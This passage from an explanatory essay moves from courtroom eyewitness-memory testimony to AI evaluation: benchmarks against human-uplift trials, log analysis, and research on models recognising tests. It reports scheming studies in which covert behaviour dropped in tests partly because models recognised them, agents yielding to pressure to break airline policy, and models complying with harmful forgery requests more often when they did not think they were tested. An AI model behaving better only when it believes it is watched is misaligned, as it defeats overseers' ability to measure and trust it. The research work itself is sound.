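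Henderson told the police that he had gone to the apartment with the gunman and waited in the hallway, but denied taking part in the shooting, so Womble may have picked the right man. Research on suggestion gives a judge reason to distrust an identification procedure, but a flawed procedure can still produce a correct identification.

### Why some judges still exclude experts

Connecticut's courts once held that the factors affecting eyewitness memory were "nothing outside the common experience of mankind". The state's Supreme Court disavowed its restrictive rulings in 2012. Two years later, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court counted 44 states, plus the District of Columbia, where trial judges could admit experts on eyewitness memory. In 2020 a federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Nolan*, holding that a defence lawyer had represented his client inadequately by not calling such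 an expert. The exception is the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the south-east, which still keeps its rule against such testimony, according to the National Academies.

Some courts have excluded experts for better reasons than the claim that jurors already know what the expert would say. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), another federal appeals court upheld a judge's exclusion of an eyewitness expert. It said the judge could convey "this general information" more reliably and efficiently through jury instructions than through "dueling experts". The generality that helped Loftus in *Chapple* counted against the expert in *Jones*, because the judge could give the jury general information himself.

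Instructions also cost nothing, which matters because most criminal defendants cannot afford an expert, and they come from a neutral judge. The National Research Council nevertheless sees many advantages in experts. They can select the research that bears on the case, bring it up to date and explain its limits, and the other side can cross-examine them. Cross-examination, which is impossible with an instruction, is particularly important for external validity. A prosecutor can ask an expert, for example, how long participants saw the culprit. Experts can also address "how fallible" memory is, a question that the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, thought jurors could not answer from daily life.

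### From a general finding to one witness

Flowe and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Yarmey's account of how experts usually connect research to a case. The expert looks for variables that were present when the witness saw the crime, finds out what effects they had in studies, and tells the jury. This method treats "stress" or "misinformation" as the same cause wherever it occurs. But in experiments, the effect of misleading information depends on who provides it, when people hear it and whether it concerns a central detail. An expert who says only that misinformation damages memory leaves out most of what would help the jury apply the finding.

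In a 2014 article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, the law professors David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin distinguished two kinds of expert evidence. *Framework testimony* describes a general finding, for example that people are better at recognising faces of their own race. *Diagnostic testimony* is about whether a particular case is an instance of that finding, for example whether own-race bias made this witness pick the wrong man. They want judges to assess the two separately, because good evidence for a general finding does not show that an expert can recognise an instance of it. Psychologists have no test for a mistaken identification comparable to the tests doctors have for some diseases.

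Similarly, the National Academies think that science can in principle estimate how accurate witnesses are under a given set of conditions, but they discourage experts from giving a numerical probability that a specific witness is right. They say that such a number would intrude on the court's role and that each case has many unknown variables.

An expert also cannot say how likely a particular defendant is to be guilty without assuming how strong the other evidence is, because the share of identifications that are correct depends on how many suspects are guilty. If studies found that witnesses picked 50% of guilty suspects and 5% of innocent ones, she could more safely say that witnesses are ten times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. The jurors could combine that ratio with the other evidence, but she would still need studies whose conditions resembled those of the crime.

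The advice may change less than it seems to. If an expert says that witnesses in conditions like these are right 70% of the time but declines to say anything about the witness in court, most jurors will apply the figure to that witness themselves.

Framework testimony leaves jurors to make an extrapolation that the expert cannot justify. But jurors have to judge the witness with or without an expert, and without one they may assume that memory works like a video camera. They also hear other evidence about the crime, which the expert should not weigh for them. Framework testimony becomes unfair when the expert mentions only the factors that count against a witness. In *Chapple*, Loftus had interviewed both witnesses, and the defence linked each of her general findings to a detail in their story. She would not have stated a conclusion about the witnesses, but the choice of findings suggested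 that they were mistaken.

An expert can reduce the problem by telling the jury which conditions researchers have tested and how large the effects were. Otgaar, Howe and Dodier (2022), in *What can expert witnesses reliably say about memory in the courtroom?*, argue that courts should hear about memory research only if other researchers have replicated it, it generalises, and its effects are large enough to matter in practice. They acknowledge that researchers on eyewitness identification have hardly discussed how large an effect must be to matter in a legal case. They also recommend that experts consider both the scenario in which a statement is accurate and the one in which it is not.

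Occasionally an expert can study the case itself. The National Research Council describes *Newsome v. McCabe* (2003), in which an expert ran an experiment with the original police photographs to test whether the police procedure had affected the identification. This is possible for system variables because the photographs still exist, but nobody can recreate the witness's fear or view of the crime.

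Courts in other legal systems ask for diagnostic testimony more readily. Otgaar and colleagues explain that Dutch experts often read the case file and give a formal opinion on, for example, whether a statement is valid. They found 13 cases from 2021 in a Dutch legal database that concerned expert work by legal psychologists, and nine of those cases involved possible false confessions. But they cite research in which Dutch experts used different methods to assess abuse allegations, so the answer a court receives may depend on which expert it asks.

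### False-memory experts in the Weinstein and Maxwell trials

Loftus testified for the defence at the New York trials of Harvey Weinstein in 2020 and Ghislaine Maxwell in 2021. At both trials, she gave framework testimony about how memories can change or become contaminated, but did not say that any accuser had a false memory. Jurors convicted Weinstein on two of five charges and Maxwell on five of six. An appeals court overturned Weinstein's convictions in 2024 because of testimony about uncharged acts, not because of the memory evidence. The verdicts don't show whether the jurors believed Loftus, since they may have accepted her testimony and still found the accusers' memories accurate.

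These appearances angered some memory researchers. Otgaar and colleagues quote Charan Ranganath, who complained that lawyers have used memory research "to defend predators" and that people have generalised it further than the wider literature on memories of abuse supports. They also quote Jessica Cantlon, who objected that one study of false memories "isn't good evidence for false memories of rape".

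Which memory experiments are relevant depends largely on what the defence claims. Maxwell's defence argued that the passage of time, media coverage, lawyers and the prospect of compensation had distorted the accusers' memories. Research on misleading information is relevant to whether a witness could come to misremember who was in a room. The "lost in the mall" experiments concern a different claim, that a whole event never happened. They would mislead a jury if there were no evidence that anyone had suggested the event to the witness. A judge can check this before the expert testifies by requiring the defence to identify the suggestion and say which part of the memory it is supposed to have changed.

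### English judges who cite research themselves

In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), an investor sued a bank over investment losses. Without hearing from an expert on memory, Mr Justice Leggatt wrote that the legal system had not absorbed a century of psychological research. He said that people wrongly take vivid and confident memories to be accurate, and that preparing for trial can reshape what a witness remembers. He concluded that judges in commercial cases should rely little, if at all, on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and instead draw inferences from documents and known or probable facts.

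This may be sensible advice for a dispute between companies that kept good records, but other judges began to cite it in quite different cases. In *Kogan v Martin* (2019), a former couple disagreed about whether one of them, Julia Kogan, had helped to write the screenplay of the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. They had lived together and talked about the script at home, so many of their exchanges left no record. The trial judge relied on *Gestmin* and rejected her claim. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It said that *Gestmin* had not laid down a general principle, and that although memory is fallible, judges must still make findings from all the evidence, including what witnesses say. At the retrial, another judge found that Kogan was a joint author with a 20% share.

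Chris Brewin, a psychologist who helped to rescore the "lost in the mall" transcripts, has complained that overgeneralisations such as "memories are fluid and malleable" are appearing in judgments. Leggatt had used that description. A lawyer could have cross-examined an expert who said this, asking how often memories change and whether the research covered business meetings, but the parties can challenge a judge's statement in a judgment only by appealing.

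### More discerning jurors or more sceptical ones?

An expert can make jurors less willing to convict without helping them. These invented figures show the share of mock jurors who vote guilty after reading about a strong or weak identification.

| What jurors receive | Strong identification | Weak identification |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 70% | 50% |
| Help that makes them more sceptical | 50% | 30% |
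| Help that makes them more discerning | 70% | 30% |

The National Research Council reports that jury instructions usually make jurors more suspicious of all identifications. It cites a study of New Jersey's detailed instructions, which found that jurors relied less on strong and weak identifications alike. A few studies had better results when jurors received the instructions before the eyewitness testified, or with visual aids. The National Academies add that newer instructions may help jurors distinguish between witnesses if they explain why a witness's confidence when first identifying someone deserves more weight than confidence in court.

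Experiments on the effect of expert testimony give mixed results. In 1989 Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and Hedy Dexter found that mock jurors who heard an expert paid more attention to how well the witness had seen the culprit and how the police had run the line-up. But in a 2009 study using real eyewitnesses of known accuracy, Kristy Martire and Richard Kemp found that expert evidence made no appreciable difference to how well participants told accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones.

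When researchers invent a witness, they decide which conditions make the identification weak, and the expert usually discusses the same conditions, so jurors can do well by following the expert. With a real witness, jurors do well only if the expert's advice helps them work out whether that person was right, as they must at trial. McCloskey and Egeth's doubt has therefore held up better than one might expect after four decades, although it supports improving expert testimony as much as excluding it.

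### Mock juries and violent games

Nearly all these studies use mock jurors, and the United States Supreme Court has been dismissive of such research. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), an Arkansas judge had removed prospective jurors who said they could never vote for the death penalty. Ardia McCree argued that this left a jury more likely to convict him, and cited 15 studies. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, found only six directly relevant. The Court had already considered three of the six in 1968 and thought them too tentative. The other three did not use sworn jurors deciding the fate of a real defendant, and two of them did not try to simulate jury deliberations.

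The lack of deliberation is a specific fault that researchers can correct. Insisting on real jurors is much less reasonable, because no court would let researchers try the same capital defendant before two differently selected juries. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall relied on the agreement between studies with different participants and methods, much as New Jersey's court later did with eyewitness research. The majority's criticism did not decide the case, because Rehnquist assumed the studies were right and still ruled against McCree. In his view, the Constitution does not require a jury to contain a balance of opinions.

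In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors, partly by citing laboratory studies. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the research did not prove that the games cause minors to act aggressively, and that nearly all of it showed only correlation. That is unfair to the experiments that randomly assigned participants to different games, since those can establish a cause. His criticism of what the researchers measured is more persuasive. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The game may well have caused this, but completing a word is very different from hurting someone.

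Scalia also noted that the measured effects were small, and that California's own expert, the psychologist Craig Anderson, had found similar effects from television. Anderson had also led the 1999 comparison of laboratory and field research. Its results give some reason to trust the direction of a laboratory effect, but California had to prove a serious problem because it was restricting speech. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer found the same literature sufficient. He thought that judges lacked the expertise to settle a dispute between researchers and should defer to the legislature. The majority instead made California bear the risk of uncertainty.

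## AI benchmark scores compared with trials of people using AI

In the video game studies, researchers scored word completions because they could not let children hurt each other. AI developers also often score something convenient instead of what they care about. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks whose answers are marked automatically. The model works alone or with tools the testers have chosen, so the testers can run hundreds of tasks quickly and compare models.

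SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, has 500 tasks from real software projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before somebody fixed it. The model writes a change to the code, and the benchmark then runs the tests that failed before the fix, which should now pass, along with tests that already passed, to check that the change has not broken something else.

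People who use AI at work or at home rarely have tasks as tidy as those in benchmarks. They may leave out an important fact, or not know what they want until they see a first attempt. The work may take weeks, and a colleague or customer may need to approve the result. Benchmarks mostly leave out these complications because including them would make scoring slow and subjective.

A benchmark score shows how well a model does, while a randomised trial of people using AI shows how much better or worse they do with the model than without it. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly adds nothing for people who would have found the same answers with a search engine. Researchers usually call this difference in people's performance "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the word implies an improvement and the effect may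 be zero or negative.

### Medical advice and laboratory biology

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared models working alone with people using the same models. They gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone usually named a relevant condition, but people using them did so much less often, and no more often than the control group. Some of the people using models left out important symptoms, and others overlooked a correct suggestion.

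Both conditions used the same scenarios and models, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence that the interaction caused the loss. The size of the loss for real patients is less clear, because they know their own symptoms better than someone reading a scenario does, but may also be frightened.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that outperform experts on benchmarks also help beginners in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks from June 2025, participants worked without instruction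 on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a large benefit from AI. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

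Other results weakly favour AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

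The participants' conversations with the models help explain the modest effect. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a beginner could hardly notice. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

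Hong and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap between the benchmarks and the trial. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language that a beginner would not use, so the scores may overestimate how much a model can help beginners. Or the participants may not have learned to use the models well in four hours of training, in which case the trial underestimates what beginners with more skill in using AI could do. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Including another group with much longer training in using AI would have helped to separate the two explanations.

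### Code that passes the tests

A benchmark can overstate a model's usefulness even when no user is involved, if passing the tests is easier than satisfying the people who receive the work. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined this with the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

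Maintainers sometimes disagree about what counts as good work, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes were human-written, and they accepted 68% of the human ones. METR counted that rate as a score of 100%, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On this scale, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

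The adjustment is less precise than METR's margins of error suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure is based on 47 changes, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would then have an adjusted score between about 42% and 63%. But the unadjusted gap is 35 points, and a gap of at least 18 points appeared in each of the three projects, so this uncertainty is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

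Some of the rejected code did not solve the problem or broke something else. Other code worked, but the maintainer found it verbose or inconsistent with the project's standards. Each model got one attempt and no comments, while the human-written changes had been through review before the projects accepted them. With better instructions or a second attempt, the models might have fixed many of these faults, so the result depends partly on how testers used them. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work.

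### Developers working with and without AI

In early 2025, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, and many people expected them to save programmers a lot of time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested whether AI saved time on 246 real tasks, with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

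Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Even afterwards, they thought that AI had reduced it by 20%. In the raw averages, the slowdown was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, and the models lacked their knowledge of unwritten rules. In early tests, AI agents (models that take a series of actions on their own) could often write the main part of a fix for these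 projects but left out documentation or tests. METR's maintainers later rejected some working code for similar reasons.

The result does not apply to programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues say AI may well speed up work on new or unfamiliar projects. The evidence for the slowdown is also fairly weak, because its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Under the trial guidelines, novel causal claims should meet a threshold of *p* = 0.005, and a result with an interval that close to zero would not meet it. METR (2025) thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

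METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). A negative number in the table means developers finished sooner when they could use AI.

| Developers | Study began | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

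Both later intervals include zero, but the estimates probably understate how much AI speeds up developers. More developers than before refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

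Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the others. AI would save 20 of the 100 hours, or 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers will estimate a saving of only 10 hours in 80, or 12.5%.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, outside analyst TFD (2026) re-examined the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These estimates fit METR's explanation, but they can't show how much AI would have helped with tasks that nobody submitted.

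Evidence from outside the trials suggests much larger gains, although it has the opposite bias. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each piece of work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. By this measure, they worked 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity, because people use AI mostly where they expect it to help, and sometimes for things they would not otherwise bother to do. For instance, someone who codes four times faster for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

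In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times faster. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median estimates were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The respondents were volunteers, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who had reason to distrust such estimates, reported smaller gains than any other group. The survey is decent evidence of what people believe, but the original developer trial gives reason not to treat their estimates as measurements.

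### What full transcripts reveal

Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is. Testers may give it poor instructions, withhold a tool it needs or stop it too soon. AI researchers call the effort to get the best performance out of a model *elicitation*, and a test that does this badly *under-elicits* it. The marking may also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks make up about one in six of the whole benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were flawed. But a faulty test may also reject bad answers. When METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks, they found a valid change for only one.

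A score alone can't show which of these problems occurred. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call for log analysis, which means examining the whole record of a test, including the instructions, every action the agent took, any error messages and the marking. This can reveal, for example, that an agent found the answer in a blog post, or that it failed because a tool was broken.

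Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the method on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a customer played by another AI model. The agent must follow the airline's written policy and can look up and change bookings in a database. They scored 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the share of tasks each completed correctly in all five attempts. A model with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed five times in a row only 33% of the time.

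Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the supposedly correct answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking. Without these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the scores on half of the benchmark mostly reflected errors in the tasks.

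Kirgis and colleagues first looked at tasks that nearly every model failed. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it is more likely to find ones that lower scores than ones that raise them, so the corrected score could be somewhat too high.

The same logs also showed how a score could make a model look better than it is. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by giving an undeserved refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The overall score does not show this difference, which would matter to an airline with persistent customers.

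Someone who simply wants a task done can reasonably judge an agent by its results alone, but testers use a benchmark to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that copied an answer from a blog may fail when no blog has the answer. Finding such shortcuts is difficult because nobody can read thousands of long logs, so testers have to use AI models to read them, and those models make mistakes too. In METR's study of coding transcripts, the AI model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold gain from no gain, but not a 50% gain from a 100% gain. Kirgis and colleagues checked each apparently faulty task by hand, which is manageable with 50 tasks but much harder with 5,000.

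Log analysis cannot replace a trial of people using AI. Researchers may be able to explain an agent's benchmark score from logs of it working alone, but they can't learn from those logs how a confused patient would have phrased the question or what a developer would have done without AI.

### Trials of models that are already old

None of these trials tested the models of late 2026. The developers in the original METR trial mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the biology participants had models from mid-2025. The biology trial added new models as they were released, but participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Adding models kept participants close to the best available but made the result harder to attribute to any one model.

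Newer models probably help novices more than mid-2025 models did, because models have improved and people have had more practice with them. But nobody can use the newer models' higher benchmark scores to calculate how much more they help, because the trial showed that a model's scores can be only loosely related to how much it helps novices. Public versions of newer models may also refuse requests that the trial's unfiltered models would have answered. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

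The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The biology trial doesn't show that those safeguards were unnecessary, because its confidence interval is too wide and it left out parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

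Better models also make some trials harder to run. Once people depend on AI, researchers have to pay them more to work without it, and those who agree may not be typical. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, so that nobody could withhold particular tasks from the study. But it expects that even more developers would then refuse to take part. In its follow-up study, one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

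## Experiments on AI models that recognise they are being tested

Like some of the firearms examiners in Houston, AI models can sometimes recognise a test, because its text often looks different from what real users write.

Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for several things that need separate evidence. A model may be able to tell tests from real use when asked. Its internal activity may differ between tests and real use. It may write, unprompted, that it is probably being tested. It may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Only changed behaviour directly biases a safety result. None of these things requires the model to be conscious.

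A little algebra shows why behaviour matters most. Suppose a model classes a share *r* of tests as tests, and wrongly classes a share *f* of real conversations as tests. It misbehaves at rate *b*₁ in the conversations it classes as tests and at rate *b*₂ in the others. Its overall rate is *r b*₁ + (1 − *r*)*b*₂ in tests and *f b*₁ + (1 − *f*)*b*₂ in real use, so:

rate in tests − rate in real use = (*r* − *f*)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

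If *r* is 80%, *f* is 20%, *b*₁ is 1% and *b*₂ is 6%, testers see misbehaviour in 2% of conversations and users see it in 5%. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ were equal, testers and users would see the same rate, even if the model recognised every test. The formula leaves out all other differences between tests and real use, such as harder questions.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Evaluation Differential* that an average score cannot reveal the gap between a model's behaviour in test-like and realistic settings, even when the score covers both. If the two settings are equally common, a model that misbehaves half the time in each gets the same average as one that always misbehaves in realistic settings and never in test-like ones. Running more tests does not reveal the gap either, so researchers have to measure the two settings separately.

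### Telling tests from real use when asked

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues published the best-known study of whether AI models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to say whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. Each score is the area under an ROC curve, which researchers also draw for line-ups. Here, the area is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

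Later papers give different figures for how well people did on the same task. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, puts the human score at about 0.92, clearly above the best model's score. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, put it at 0.819. They used only the chat transcripts, so their figure may cover only that part of the dataset and, if so, is not comparable with the models' 0.83.

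Li and colleagues tested 12 models on a newer collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored higher than their predecessors.

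Some of this success may come from irrelevant clues. Li and colleagues found that, among real conversations, which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. If most of the real conversations in a dataset come from Claude, a model can score well partly by recognising Claude's style.

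Asking a model about tests may also make it more suspicious. The score depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so it doesn't change if they all seem more test-like by the same amount. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming that the models answer honestly.

Smaller models with publicly available weights do worse. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 of them on the chat transcripts. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. *Instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family of models, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

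Most tests look like exams and most real requests look like chat, so a model can tell them apart by format alone. Nayan and colleagues checked this with a dataset by Devbunova that includes real requests rewritten as exam questions and test items written as conversation. The best model's score fell to 0.622. Two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 fell to 0.508 and 0.491, no better than guessing, apparently because they had been recognising the format of a benchmark.

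### Signals inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer, instead of asking it questions. They average the activity separately for examples related to testing and examples related to real use, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction called a *linear probe*. They score a new prompt by how far its activity lies along that direction.

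Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used this method on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their main probe separated tests from real use with a score of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a rule based on prompt length. They then applied it to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception, and it classed these shares as test-like:

| Prompts | Classed as test-like |
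|---|---|
| Insider trading | 100% |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 94% |
| Role-playing | 81% |
| AI Liar | 37% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the AI Liar prompts did better because they are shorter and closer to real situations. That would be useful to test writers, but the probe has weaknesses. They picked the best of 80 layers using the same prompts they used to report its score, so the score is somewhat too high. A probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no" answers, with no context about testing, scored 0.682, so part of the signal may have nothing to do with tests.

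Devbunova's experiment raises a more serious doubt. She trained a standard probe on a smaller Llama model, using benchmark questions and ordinary chat. The probe classed 94.5% of real requests as tests when she rewrote them in benchmark format, but it classed none of the conversational test items as tests. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised every conversational test item. The model may therefore represent something about purpose as well as format. But Devbunova checked the second probe on new prompts from the same four collections, so it might have learned to recognise those collections rather than purpose.

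Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models for evaluation awareness. The models had from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers set by training. They report a *power law*, in which each doubling of a model's size multiplies the strength of the signal by the same factor. They measured strength as the distance between the probe's score and 0.5. That distance cannot exceed 0.5, so the law cannot hold indefinitely as models grow. They also used the best layer from each model, which would tend to favour larger models slightly because they usually have more layers to choose from.

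Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the pattern, because they suspected that those models had seen test material in training. They tested only one or two sizes of most other families. Manek (2026) included Qwen and tested more sizes in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, and found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test prompts. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, scores rose from 0.711 to 0.792, fell to 0.690 and partly recovered. In Gemma 2, they fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586 as the models grew. These results rule out a universal law, but the signal may still grow with size in some families. Neither study covers the largest commercial models, whose internal activity outsiders can't examine.

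A signal that researchers can read from a model also may not affect what the model does. In Manek's study, a small Llama model had the strongest signal but did no better than chance when he asked it directly, although it gave usable answers to only 60% of the questions.

### What models write about being tested

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers count how often this reasoning mentions a test. Li and colleagues report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of its runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's tests. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model was most aware of being tested.

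Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text. The translations showed signs that the model believed it was being tested in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. If the translations are accurate, counting only the cases where a model says it is being tested would miss many others.

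Even when a model mentions a test, the remark is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. The model may have acted the same way without making the remark. The prompts that lead to such remarks may also differ from other prompts in ways that affect behaviour.

An experiment in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) illustrates the second problem. Abdelnabi and Salem gave harmful requests to the reasoning model QwQ. It complied in 16% of the cases where its reasoning mentioned being tested and 39% of the cases where it did not. They think it complied more often in the second group because those requests were less harmful. In an experiment with different tasks, strengthening the model's internal signal of being tested made it comply more often.

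Researchers get better evidence by editing a model's written reasoning and observing how its behaviour changes. OpenAI and Apollo did this in their 2025 work on *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. After they trained models not to act covertly, covert behaviour became less common in tests, but the models also reasoned more about their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising tests.

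This is some of the strongest evidence that a belief about testing can change a safety result, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. It doesn't show how much of the improvement was false. An inserted sentence about an honesty test may also act as a cue to be honest, which could improve the model's behaviour whatever it believes about who is watching.

The effect also varies between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because they learned about tests during training, even if they never mention being tested. So a developer who sees no such remarks can't assume the result is unaffected.

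### Changing the signal inside the model

*Steering* means directly strengthening or weakening a signal inside a model. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe on passages of reasoning that did or did not mention a test, then altered some of each model's weights to push the model towards or away from recognising a test. They used 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University and forging one from "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the task.

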